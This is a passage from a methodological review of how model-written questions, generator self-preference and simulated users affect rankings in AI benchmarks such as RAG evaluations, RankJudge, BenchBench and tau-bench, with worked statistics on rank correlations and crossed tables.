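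The choice of answer key greatly affected the results in the 2024 paper. When the researchers kept the model-written queries but counted only the passage used to generate each query as relevant, tau with the real-query ranking fell from 0.82 to 0.16. At 0.16, the two rankings put a pair of runs in the same order only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Many passages can answer the same query, and this key penalises a system for finding the others. It is also the easiest key to produce, because the source passage for each query is already known.

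### Ranking retriever settings and answering models

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever finds relevant chunks of text and a language model uses them to write an answer. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested whether RAG systems rank in the same order on model-written questions as on human-written ones.

The researchers used four datasets. SQuAD and ASQA are public and based on Wikipedia, and the other two contain questions people had asked internal chatbots at the software company Pega. For each dataset, GPT-4o wrote 100 questions with reference answers, and the researchers compared these questions with 94 to 100 human ones.

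One experiment varied the retriever and kept the answering model (GPT-4o mini) fixed. Three versions of the retriever returned at most 1, 5 or 10 chunks, and a fourth always returned 10, even if they matched the question poorly. The human-written and model-written benchmarks mostly ranked the four versions alike. The average rank correlation (tau) was 0.84 when answers were scored with BLEU, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, and 0.67 with two other measures of similarity.

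The other experiment used the same retriever throughout and compared five answering models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a 7-billion-parameter Llama. The two benchmarks often ranked the models differently, and for some combinations of dataset and metric the order was partly reversed.

van Elburg and colleagues offer two explanations. One is task mismatch. GPT-4o's questions were generally more specific than the human ones, except on SQuAD, where the human questions were already specific but had answers of about four words. The other is style: GPT-4o wrote the questions and reference answers and was also one of the answering models, so the benchmark might reward answers that sound like GPT-4o.

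The evidence slightly favours mismatch. The disagreement persisted with two metrics that don't use the reference answers, so the style of those answers is probably not the whole problem. These metrics measure whether an answer is relevant and whether the retrieved text supports it. GPT-4o mini scored both metrics on both benchmarks, so the questions themselves seem to have changed the ranking.

Refusals could be part of the reason. The researchers told the models to decline questions that the retrieved text couldn't answer, and scored each refusal as zero on the other metrics. Vague human questions may prompt more refusals, which would lower the scores of cautious models most. This would be an interaction between question source and model, but not favouritism towards GPT-4o.

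The experiment compared too few systems to be conclusive. Four settings form only six pairs, so reversing one pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.67. An average of 0.84 is about what we would see if the rankings matched exactly on two datasets and differed by one swap on the other two. More retrieved text also generally helped, which made the settings easy to rank. With five answering models, a random order would give a negative tau about 41% of the time. If some models were nearly equal in quality, 100 questions might be too few to rank them reliably on either benchmark.

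A more direct test of the style explanation would be to check whether GPT-4o moved up on its own questions, then repeat the experiment with questions written by Claude.

Context precision, which measures whether relevant chunks appear near the top of the results, was high for every retriever setting on GPT-4o's questions. On most of the human benchmarks, though, the setting with one chunk did clearly worse. Average tau was only 0.08. A question written from one document can often be answered from one chunk, so the benchmark may not show the benefit of retrieving more. All the systems also scored higher on GPT-4o's questions than on human ones, which is another level shift.

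### Short real queries and detailed synthetic ones

The gap was especially large for a student chatbot at the Warsaw University of Technology. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, had Google's Gemini Notebook write 1,851 questions from the chatbot's documents. They also asked students in a survey what they had recently needed to know, and collected 322 real queries from 89 of them.

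The two sets differed in three ways that someone could check before testing any system:

- **Length.** Gemini's questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8. Gemini might ask which administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, where a student would just type "Timetable?".
- **Coverage.** Gemini's questions drew on 165 sources, the students' on 53. A single source, the academic calendar, accounted for a quarter of the students' queries that had a source at all.
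- **Answerability.** All of Gemini's questions had an answer in the documents. Almost half of the students' queries (49%) had no single source that could answer them, often because they needed live or personal information.

Kucia and Gawlik then measured how often each retriever placed the right source in its top five results, which they could do for only 165 of the real queries. Dense retrieval compares the meaning of texts, and hybrid retrieval also matches exact keywords. ChromaDB and Qdrant are databases that store the documents.

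| Retriever | Gemini's questions | Students' queries | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB, dense | 82.0% | 52.7% | 29.3 |
| Qdrant, dense | 84.9% | 54.5% | 30.4 |
| Qdrant, hybrid | 89.6% | 52.7% | 36.9 |

All three retrievers lost at least 29 points. The different sizes of the two sets don't explain the drop, because the hybrid retriever scored at least 82.4% on each of 1,000 random samples of 165 Gemini questions.

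The effect of keyword matching also seems to depend on where the questions come from. Adding it to Qdrant raised the score by 4.7 points on Gemini's questions but lowered it by 1.8 on the students'. This is probably because long questions written from a document share many of its words, while a query of one or two words offers few words to match. Someone who relied on Gemini's questions would choose the hybrid retriever, which took 2.7 seconds per query compared with 1.6 for Qdrant's dense version, and get no better results for students.

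None of these retrievers is a Gemini model, so favouritism towards the generator's family can't explain the difference.

The reversal is weak evidence because dense retrieval beat hybrid on the students' queries by only 1.8 points, or three queries out of 165. The real queries are also a poor test of retrieval. They concentrate on so few sources that a system that always returned the five most requested sources would score 54.5%, as high as the best retriever in the table. Students may also write more briefly in a survey than they would to a chatbot. The safer conclusion is that keyword matching's advantage on Gemini's questions did not carry over to real ones.

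Systems don't always rank differently on synthetic and realistic queries. *AgentSearchBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding suitable AI agents, also reports notably lower scores on realistic queries than on synthetic ones. But dense retrievers and retrievers designed to find tools stayed well ahead of keyword search on both kinds of query.

### Knowing the answer before searching

A generator with access to the target document, or with detailed knowledge of the subject, may write a query that no ordinary user could have thought of. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*. Their study had a better control than the others because the people and the models described the same information needs.

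One study used UQV100, a collection of 100 short stories, each about someone who needs information. Crowdworkers had read the stories and written 10,835 queries they would type to find that information. Eight models, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote another 77,004 under five kinds of instruction. In one story, a friend worries about mad cow disease after a trip to the UK. A person might search for its symptoms in humans, but a model asked about "classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", terms a worried traveller would probably learn only from the search results.

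Ma and colleagues flagged a concept as coming from the answer if it was missing from the story and from every human query on that topic but prominent in the relevant documents. Flagged concepts made up 7.4% of the meaningful concepts in the models' queries and appeared in 97 of the 100 topics. The method flags too many concepts. When people checked 220 of the flagged concepts, they judged that only 45.5% would require research and another 22.7% would require relevant personal experience.

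Instructions helped only partly. With a plain prompt, 33.5% of queries contained at least one flagged concept. Telling the model to avoid anything the story didn't support reduced this to 20.7%, while asking it to write as an expert raised it to 41.5%. Generating many queries and filtering them worked much better, and produced a query with no flagged concepts for 99 topics. Changing the generator would probably not help much, since the choice of model explained less than 1% of the variation in how densely these concepts appeared, while the topic explained about 67%.

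Such words help a search system. Removing them lowered NDCG for the top ten results by 0.066, more than removing the same number of other words did. But they explained less than 2% of the variation in scores, so they are not the main reason results differ between human-written and model-written queries.

A bigger problem was that the models' queries retrieved many documents nobody had judged. People had judged 91% of the top ten results for human queries, but only 59% for queries the models wrote with the plain prompt. NDCG, which counts unjudged documents as irrelevant, fell from 0.203 on human queries to 0.161 on the models'. Bpref, which is designed for incomplete judgments, rose from 0.169 to 0.213. Whether the models' queries look harder or easier than human ones therefore depends on the metric. This problem is smaller in the NIST data, where assessors judged results for both kinds of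 query.

### How instructions change agreement with real queries

Even with one generator, agreement with real queries can depend on how the researcher prompts the model. Studies of "tip-of-the-tongue" searches, in which someone describes a film or person they can't name, show this. *Tip of the Tongue Query Elicitation for Simulated Evaluation* (2025) introduced a way to check generated queries by comparing the ranking of search systems they produce with the ranking produced by real forum posts about the same items.

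In *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write queries in Chinese, Japanese and Korean and compared 27 search systems per language. They kept the source articles in the target language and gave the instructions either in that language or in English. English instructions raised average tau from 0.45 to 0.55 in Japanese, but lowered it from 0.74 to 0.65 in Chinese and from 0.74 to 0.71 in Korean. The real queries are an imperfect standard because the researchers filled gaps with machine translations of English posts.

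The choice of statistic matters for the Japanese results. With Japanese instructions, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between systems' scores was 0.95, but tau was 0.45, which means that more than a quarter of the pairs of systems were in a different order. A few very weak or very strong systems can produce this gap.

### What remains open about interaction

In these studies, systems often score differently overall on model-written queries than on human ones, but the direction varies. They scored higher on GPT-4o's and Gemini's questions and lower on T5's queries, and in the UQV100 study the direction depended on the metric. So no standard correction would turn a score on model-written queries into a score on real ones. The same caution probably applies when a model simulates a user in conversation, since its messages may also be better informed and fuller than those of the person it imitates.

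Some evidence suggests that the effect of using generated queries depends on a system's design, such as whether it uses keyword matching or how many chunks it retrieves. No one has properly tested whether the effect also depends on the system sharing a model family with the generator, though some of the necessary data exist. One of the 27 systems in He and colleagues' study is based on GPT-4o, the model that wrote the queries, but overall correlations can't show whether that system benefited. The NIST data include GPT-based and other runs, real and GPT-4-written queries, and human judgments for all of them, so researchers could now estimate this interaction by adding a term for it to the analysis.

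That estimate would be imprecise because there are only 18 GPT-4 queries and 51 real ones. If the gap between GPT-based and other runs typically varies by 0.15 from query to query, chance would move the estimated advantage by about 0.04, and only an advantage of about 0.08 or more would stand out clearly. The second-best and third-best runs were 0.03 apart, so a bias large enough to swap them could easily go unnoticed.

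## Benchmarks that repeat the test with a second generator

A benchmark's developers can check for favouritism without any human-written prompts by having a second model write part of the test. If the first generator has an unfair advantage on its own prompts, it should lose that advantage on the second model's prompts. Several benchmark papers from 2026 report this check, often in an appendix, and most conclude that the bias is small or absent. Some of these conclusions rest on statistics that can't separate favouritism from a model's ability or from the difficulty of the prompts. In the check with the clearest effect, switching generators moved one of the two down five places in the ranking and the other up eight.

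The benchmarks test different skills. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models as judges, which have to find the flaw in one of two long conversations. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) introduces ATAD, in which models look for whatever doesn't fit in a short passage. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has models write exam questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and social reasoning. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RetailBridge, a set of questions about a simulated retailer's records. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) gives models tasks that require online tools.

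| Study | Generators | Sample | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | GPT-5.5, then Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 judges, 652 conversation pairs in the main version | Change in rank; rank correlation for the other 19 judges | GPT-5.5 from 2nd to 7th, Opus 4.7 from 11th to 3rd; 0.979 |
| Yoa and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B | 12 models, 700 questions per generator | Generator's family minus other models, on the generator's test | Published as −0.57 to +2.00 points; the formula gives −9.1 to +13.9 |
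| Zheng and colleagues | Six models, eight in one part | 10 to 12 models, 14,893 questions | A family's score on its own questions minus its score on others' | −9.1 to +2.6 points in the part with eight generators |
| Choi and colleagues | Qwen3.6-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 models, 560 questions per generator | Family advantage after removing question difficulty and model ability | +1.0, −1.1 and −2.8 points, none significant |
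| Kamiński and colleagues | A pool of model families | 24 models, 750 tasks | A model's score on its family's tasks minus its score on others'; rank correlation without own-family tasks | Mean +0.5 points, range −19.0 to +28.2; 0.997 |

### Reading a crossed table

In the most informative design, every generator writes a test and every model takes all of them. This gives a table with a column for each generator and a row for each evaluated model. The following part of ATAD's results covers the four generators themselves:

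| Evaluated model | GPT-4o's test | Gemini's test | Claude's test | Llama's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.4% | 44.7% | 62.7% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.9% | 44.3% | 61.9% | 57.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.9% | 47.4% | 63.3% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.4% | 43.6% | 64.6% | 51.4% |

The largest differences are between columns. All four models score about 72% on GPT-4o's test and about 45% on Gemini's, which is a level shift. To find out whether a generator favours itself, we need to know whether it gains more from its own test than the other models do:

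advantage = (its score on its own test − its average on the other tests) − (the same difference for the other models)

GPT-4o scores 72.4% on its own test and averages 50.5% on the other three, a difference of 22.0 points. The other three models average 72.4% on GPT-4o's test and 54.5% elsewhere, a difference of 17.9 points. GPT-4o's difference is therefore 4.1 points larger. The same calculation gives −2.5 for Gemini, −2.8 for Claude and −1.3 for Llama. With 700 questions per test, chance would typically move each of these four results by about 2 points, so only GPT-4o looks like it may have an advantage on its own test.

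Even that figure is misleading, because it comes almost entirely from the last column. GPT-4o did unusually badly on Llama's test, scoring 44.0% while the other three scored 51% to 58%. Without Llama's test, GPT-4o's advantage falls to 0.5 points. The interaction between generator and model therefore looks more like one test being difficult for GPT-4o than like a generator writing tests that favour itself. A single advantage figure can't distinguish the two, which is a good reason to publish the whole table.

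### ATAD's index mixes advantage with ability

Yoa and colleagues summarise their results with a simpler statistic, the Bias Index. For GPT-4o's test, it is the average score of the four GPT models minus the average score of the other eight. They report −0.53 for GPT, −0.24 for Gemini, 2.00 for Claude and −0.57 for Llama, and conclude that no family does better on its own test.

Those figures don't match the paper's own scores. Applying the formula to all 12 models gives +13.9 for GPT, −4.8 for Gemini, −9.1 for Claude and +4.3 for Llama.

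The larger numbers don't show favouritism either, because the index uses only one test at a time. If the GPT models are simply better than the others, the index for GPT-4o's test will be positive even if the test is fair. The GPT models lead the rest by 13.0 points on Claude's test, nearly as much as on GPT-4o's. Much of this lead comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which do badly on every test. On one set of five-option questions Claude 3.5 Haiku got 2% right, when guessing would give 20%, so it may have been answering in the wrong format. One such model is enough to make its own family look disadvantaged and the other families look favoured.

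Yoa and colleagues also point out that no model came first on a test generated by its own family. This argument has the same weakness, since a model can have an unfair advantage and still lose to a better one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also beat GPT-4o on the test GPT-4o generated by only 0.4 points, or three questions out of 700.

The way ATAD selects questions also complicates the comparison. One model writes a question, a second checks it, and a third tries to solve it. If the solver succeeds, the writer makes the question harder, and this repeats until the solver fails or the process reaches a limit. In the main tests, the same model plays all three roles, so the test it produces tends to contain questions it got wrong. As with BenchMaker's hard questions, this could hide an advantage the model gets from having written the questions.

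An extra experiment by Yoa and colleagues suggests that the choice of solver affects scores. They made a test with Claude Sonnet 4 as writer, GPT-4o as checker and Gemini 2.0 Flash as solver, and compared seven models' scores on it with their averages on the four original tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash dropped by 4.4 points, from first place to third. The other six models' scores changed by −2.5 to +1.6 points, with GPT-4o gaining the most. This is only one test, but Gemini's drop is what we would expect if a benchmark selects questions that a particular model fails. Researchers who swap generators should therefore change one role at a time.

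### BenchBench: own questions and others' questions

Zheng and colleagues study how well models design benchmarks. They condense existing benchmarks into "domain cards", which list topics, typical terms and a few sample questions. Each generator receives the same cards and the same quotas for difficulty and question format. The generators also write the answer keys, and a model then removes questions that look ambiguous or have a wrong answer. Two people checked 146 questions and found a fatal flaw in only five, so mistakes in the keys should produce less bias than in Silencer's experiments.

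Zheng and colleagues look for favouritism by comparing each family's accuracy on its own questions with its accuracy on other families' questions. This avoids the problem with ATAD's index because it compares the same models' scores. They describe the effects across their nine test sets as measurable but usually modest. The English computer science set covers the most families, adding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast to the usual six generators.

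However, as with SemVerBench, a family will also score lower on its own questions if it writes harder ones. Zheng and colleagues warn of this, and their results allow a rough correction because they report the overall share of correct answers from all 12 evaluated models on each generator's questions. The table below shows each family's gap after subtracting the difference in difficulty.

| Family | Own questions minus others' | How much easier its questions were for all models | Gap after correction |
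|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | +2.7 | −1.0 |
| Doubao | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Llama | +1.0 | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Grok | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen | −3.1 | −4.2 | +1.1 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −3.0 | −6.1 |

Three of the eight gaps change sign. Qwen appeared to do worse on its own questions only because it wrote the hardest set, and Gemini appeared to do better on its own because it wrote the easiest.

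The correction is approximate because the difficulty figures include each family's own answers and cover only questions that software can mark, while the gaps also include some answers marked by a model. Corrected gaps of about a point are too small to distinguish from chance.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap of −6.1 points is in the opposite direction from favouritism. With one model answering 243 of its own questions, chance would typically move the gap by about 3 points, and this gap is about twice that. One possible explanation is that the test told models to answer without showing any reasoning, and Claude may have written questions it could work out step by step but not answer immediately.

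These questions were also easy. The evaluated models got about 88% of them right on average. The GPT models got 91% of the questions written by other model families right, so they could have scored at most 9 points higher on their own questions. A generator might have a larger advantage on a harder test.

Zheng and colleagues also compared the rankings that different generators' questions produced. Agreement with a reference ranking varied sharply between subjects. Some of this variation may be noise, because the generators differed in how well their questions separated strong models from weak ones. On a standard measure of this separation, GPT-5 mini's questions averaged 0.30 and Qwen's 0.19. Questions from two generators can therefore produce different rankings even if neither set is biased towards any model, because one set separates strong models from weak ones less well.

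### The retail study removes difficulty and ability together

RetailBridge's questions range from looking up a single value to combining several sources, such as finding the average review score of the products with the highest refund rate. Choi and colleagues divided the source material evenly among three generators and gave them the same instructions. The team chose the evidence for each basic question beforehand, and software checked that a database query or text search returned the answer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 then checked the questions, and three people had to approve each one. The generators therefore had little control over the content or the answer key, so the study mostly tests whether each generator's wording favours models from its own family.

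Ten models answered all 1,680 questions. Choi and colleagues then fitted a regression with question and model fixed effects, meaning that every question has its own difficulty and every model its own ability:

score = model ability + question difficulty + advantage × (model and generator are from the same family) + noise

The advantage is whatever remains on own-family questions after accounting for the other two terms. Choi and colleagues also published each model's score on each generator's questions, so we can calculate the simpler statistics from the same data:

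| Family | Same-family minus other models, as in ATAD | Own questions minus others', as in BenchBench | Fixed-effects regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −3.7 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek | +5.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 |
| Gemini | −7.5 | +0.5 | −2.8 |

DeepSeek's models are better than average, which mostly explains why its questions seem to favour them in the first column. The ten models averaged 39.2% on Qwen's questions, 41.0% on DeepSeek's and 42.8% on Gemini's. Because Qwen wrote the hardest questions and Gemini the easiest, Qwen seems to be at a disadvantage in the second column and Gemini seems to have a slight advantage. The regression corrects for differences in both model ability and question difficulty, and any researcher with a complete crossed table can use it.

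None of the three estimates was significant (all p-values were above 0.2), but this doesn't show that the questions are fair. A rough calculation suggests that chance would typically move the estimates by 1 or 2 points, so the study could easily miss a real advantage of 2 points. Showing that an advantage is too small to matter requires an equivalence test. The study also used a one-sided test for advantages, which could not have detected a disadvantage such as Gemini's −2.8 however large the sample.

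A small advantage could matter at the top of the ranking, where Qwen3.6-Plus scored 51.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 50.8%. An extra point on the third of the questions that Qwen wrote would add about 0.3 points to Qwen3.6-Plus's total, which is its entire lead. It led GPT-5.4 by 2.5 points on Qwen's questions and by 0.3 on Gemini's, but trailed by 2.0 on DeepSeek's. The three sets ranked the ten models almost identically, with a Kendall's W of 0.987 (a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1), but they can't establish which of the top two is better.

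The definition of a family also affects the result. Choi and colleagues count only Gemini 3.1 Flash as a relative of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google also makes Gemma 4 31B, which gained more than most models on Gemini's questions. The formula for crossed tables gives Gemini's family an estimated advantage of −2.5 points without Gemma and +0.4 with it. Researchers who test several definitions should decide on the main one before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose whichever gives the answer they prefer.

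Only one of the ten models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had written some of the questions itself. The other related models were from the same family as a generator, such as Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 44.3% on its own questions and averaged 47.8% on the others, while models from other families did about equally well on both. These scores give no sign that a model does better on questions it wrote itself, but one model is very little evidence.

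### DynamicMCPBench: a small average hides large gaps

In DynamicMCPBench, one model explores a set of online tools to achieve a goal, and a model from a different family turns the successful attempt into a task. An evaluated model passes only if it produces the required effects, such as fetching a year of share prices, in all three attempts. Models from many families wrote tasks, and no family contributed more than 18% of the full collection. Kamiński and colleagues took the 750 tasks for the evaluation from this collection.

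For 17 of the 24 evaluated models, some of the tasks came from their own family. On average, these models scored only 0.5 points higher on their family's tasks than on the rest, and Kamiński and colleagues conclude that there is no systematic self-preference. But the average is small because large gaps in opposite directions cancel. Ignoring the direction, the average gap was 8.5 points. These are the four largest:

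| Model | Own family's tasks | Other tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 52.2% | 24.0% | +28.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.9% | 46.4% | +25.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 41.8% | −18.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 24.0% | 43.0% | −19.0 |

Someone choosing between GLM-5.1 and a rival needs to know GLM-5.1's own gap, because an average near zero suggests only that models in general don't favour themselves. We can infer from the published scores that GLM-5.1's family wrote about 114 of the 750 tasks. With that many tasks, chance would typically move the gap by about 5 points, so it can't plausibly explain a gap of 25.5. Chance also can't easily explain GPT-5.4 mini's gap, which is based on about 46 tasks. The two negative gaps are based on 25 to 30 tasks each, and among 17 comparisons they could be partly or wholly due to chance.

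GLM-5.1's gap could still reflect easier tasks. Across all models in this benchmark, the pass rate was 39% on tasks needing one or two tools and 13% on tasks needing five or more. If GLM's family wrote more of the short tasks, every model would do better on that family's tasks. Checking this requires the other 23 models' scores on the same 114 tasks, which are missing. If those models also scored about 25 points higher on these tasks, GLM-5.1 has no special advantage.

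The scoring method could plausibly create a real advantage. To make the test repeatable, the evaluation replays recorded responses instead of contacting live tools, and a model gets an error if it makes a call with no close match in the recording. A model that tends to choose the same tools as the explorer would therefore get fewer errors. Also, only 15.5% of the required tool calls accept more than one tool. This advantage wouldn't depend on the wording of the prompts, so paraphrasing them wouldn't remove it.

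### What a high rank correlation can hide

Kamiński and colleagues noticed GLM-5.1's gap and recalculated the ranking after removing, for each model, the tasks generated by its own family. GLM-5.1 fell from 50.3% to 46.4%, and from second place to third. The new ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.997 with the original.

A correlation that high was almost guaranteed, because the new ranking is based mostly on the same tasks and answers. Seven models had no own-family tasks, so their scores could not change. A ranking based on a newly generated test would have been a much stronger check.

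The recalculation also scores each model on a different set of tasks. If GLM's tasks were easy for every model, excluding them only for GLM-5.1 would lower its score relative to the others, and its third-place rank could be too low. Excluding those tasks for every model would make the comparison fairer.

Spearman's correlation is also insensitive to a large change in a single model's rank. Without ties, its formula for *n* models is:

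1 − 6 × (sum of the squared changes in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

In DynamicMCPBench, three pairs of neighbours swapped places. Six models moved by one place each, so the sum of squared rank changes is 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36/13,800 = 0.997. If one of the 24 models had instead fallen from second place to eighth, and the six models that overtook it had each risen by one, the sum would be 36 + 6 = 42. The correlation would still be 0.982, although the developer of the model that fell would probably consider the change important.

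### RankJudge: both generators do better on their own tests

A change of this size occurred in RankJudge. For each item, the generator writes two conversations based on the same document and puts a single flaw into one of them, such as a later answer that contradicts an earlier one. The judge gets credit only if it correctly identifies the worse conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the conversations.

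On this version, GPT-5.5 ranked second of 21 judges and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked 11th. When Tang and colleagues had Opus 4.7 write the conversations instead, GPT-5.5 dropped to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose to third. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. Tang and colleagues call GPT-5.5's result a strong self-preferential bias.

They also report that the other 19 judges kept nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.979. This figure leaves out the two models that moved most. Including them wouldn't make the change obvious either, because the correlation for all 21 would have been 0.94 if the other 19 had kept exactly the same order. Anyone reporting a rank correlation for a generator swap should therefore also report the generators' own changes in rank.

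Swapping the generator can't show which ranking is more accurate. GPT-5.5 may be anywhere from the second-best to the seventh-best judge, because each version may favour the model that wrote it. Tang and colleagues analysed why Opus 4.7 does so badly on the GPT-5.5 version. They tried four revised prompts, none of which raised it to the level of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and concluded that it has a capability gap. But Opus 4.7 ranks third on the conversations it wrote itself, which suggests that some of the gap depends on which model wrote the test. A third version, written by a model outside the comparison, would help to rank both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

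The cause may be closer to Silencer's answer-key effect than to familiar wording, even though the generator received the labels in advance. The types of flaw have fuzzy boundaries, so a generator asked for an "evasive" answer applies its own definition of evasive. GPT-5.5 also rejected conversations in which it didn't find the intended flaw. As a judge, it then had to recognise flaws that already fitted its own definitions.

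The advantage also seems to go mainly to the exact model that wrote the test. The 19 judges that kept nearly the same order include other models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If this holds elsewhere, studies that mostly test other models from the generator's developer, as the retail study did, will tend to find less bias than they would by testing the generator on its own questions.

### Biases that every generator shares

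Adding a second generator can't reveal a bias that both generators share. Suppose every generator writes longer and more specific questions than people do, and one evaluated model scores 5 points higher on such questions than on ordinary ones. It gains those 5 points in every column of the crossed table. The calculated advantage is then zero, and the regression includes the 5 points in its estimate of the model's ability.

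Generators probably share biases of this kind. When models and people wrote search queries for the same needs, the choice of model made very little difference to how much the models' queries relied on knowledge a searcher wouldn't have. Models also learn from each other's outputs, as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 seem to have learned from Claude's, so a second generator from another company may not be independent of the first. Swapping generators is more informative if the two share little training history, though outsiders often can't tell whether they do.

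In the retail study, Choi and colleagues paired 300 of their generated questions with questions that experts had written about real retail databases, and asked three models which looked more human. In 52% of pairs, the models chose the generated question or couldn't tell the difference. So the generated questions look natural, at least to other models, but this doesn't show that the ten evaluated models would rank in the same order on the experts' questions.

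Choi and colleagues also tested the effect of a feature shared by all 1,680 questions, which refer to a simulated database with clean records. When they added typos, missing names and inconsistent dates to the records, accuracy on a sample of 200 questions fell 18 points, from 41% to 23%. The average difference between the easiest and hardest generator was only 3.6 points. The drop came from the data rather than the wording of the questions, and the experiment doesn't show whether messy records would change the ranking. But adding more generators that used the same clean database would not have revealed the drop.

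BenchBench's measure of ranking agreement has a related limit. Zheng and colleagues allow the reference ranking to come from either the original benchmarks or the combined results of all the generators. A reference ranking from the generators includes any biases they share, so a generator can agree with it perfectly and still rank the models differently from the way human-written questions would.

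## Tests in which a model plays the user

In a conversation test, the generator plays the user and writes each message in reply to what the evaluated model has just said. Even if two models start from the same scenario, they receive different prompts from the second message on, whereas a fixed prompt set gives every model the same questions. The generator's habits can also affect the test at every turn.

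Some of this variation is fair, because a model that asks a good question should get information that a model that doesn't ask won't. But how much the simulated user volunteers, how patient it is and when it ends the conversation also depend on which model plays the user.

Most of the studies below use τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, or one of its successors. The simulated user gets private instructions, such as which order to return, and talks to the agent, which is the model being evaluated and can look up and change records. Software then grades the agent by checking whether the final database matches the correct result. Because the simulated user does no grading, τ-bench is good for measuring the effect the simulated user has as a prompt writer.

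### One agent with different simulated users

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed the model that played the customer in 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. GPT-4o succeeded in 67.0% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o itself, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are averages of three runs, and the variation between runs suggests that chance would typically move the gap between the two Claude models by about 3 points, so a gap of nearly 9 is probably real. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at following the instructions for playing the customer, or it may have seen τ-bench in training.

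In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) found a larger range with a newer agent. They ran GPT-5.5 on 375 tasks in four domains with each of seven simulated users. They also measured how often the simulated user followed all of its instructions, such as withholding information until the agent asks for it.

| Simulated user | GPT-5.5's mean reward | Conversations in which the user followed all its instructions |
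|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | .796 | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .784 | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | .779 | 61.2% |
| Gemma 31B | .737 | 84.5% |
| Gemma 26B | .720 | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | .720 | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | .644 | 59.9% |

Each task ran only once per simulated user, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the 15-point range is too large to be. The agent's score is also a poor measure of how well the simulated user followed its instructions. Qwen3.6 35B broke its instructions in more than a third of conversations when playing the user, yet GPT-5.5 scored almost as high with it as with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

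GPT-5.5 got its lowest score with one of the two simulated users from its own family, and its score with the other tied for second-lowest. These scores don't suggest favouritism, but they aren't evidence against it either, because both user models are small and may be poor at playing customers.

These studies used only one agent, so they don't show whether changing the simulated user shifts every agent's score equally (a level shift) or affects some agents more than others (an interaction). Even a level shift can distort a comparison if the agents were tested with different simulated users. If one developer reports a τ-bench score with Sonnet 3.7 as the user and another reports one with Sonnet 4.5, the second score could be 9 points higher even if the agent is no better.

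### Simulated users and real people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of simulated users with people. In it, 451 people played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and 31 simulated users then played the customer in the same tasks. GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation, probably because they were bad at following the task instructions.

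Most simulated users made the test easier, perhaps because they gave fuller answers than people did. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and possibly an order number, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered the same request in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People were also much less polite.

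Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, found a similar pattern outside customer service. They took 1,000 real chatbot conversations in 16 areas, such as health and job applications, and had seven simulated users attempt the same tasks with GPT-4o mini. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told only to act as a human user, and 2,102 when given a detailed persona. UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, was an exception and wrote 90. The simulated users also tended to reveal more about themselves and give more positive feedback than real users did.

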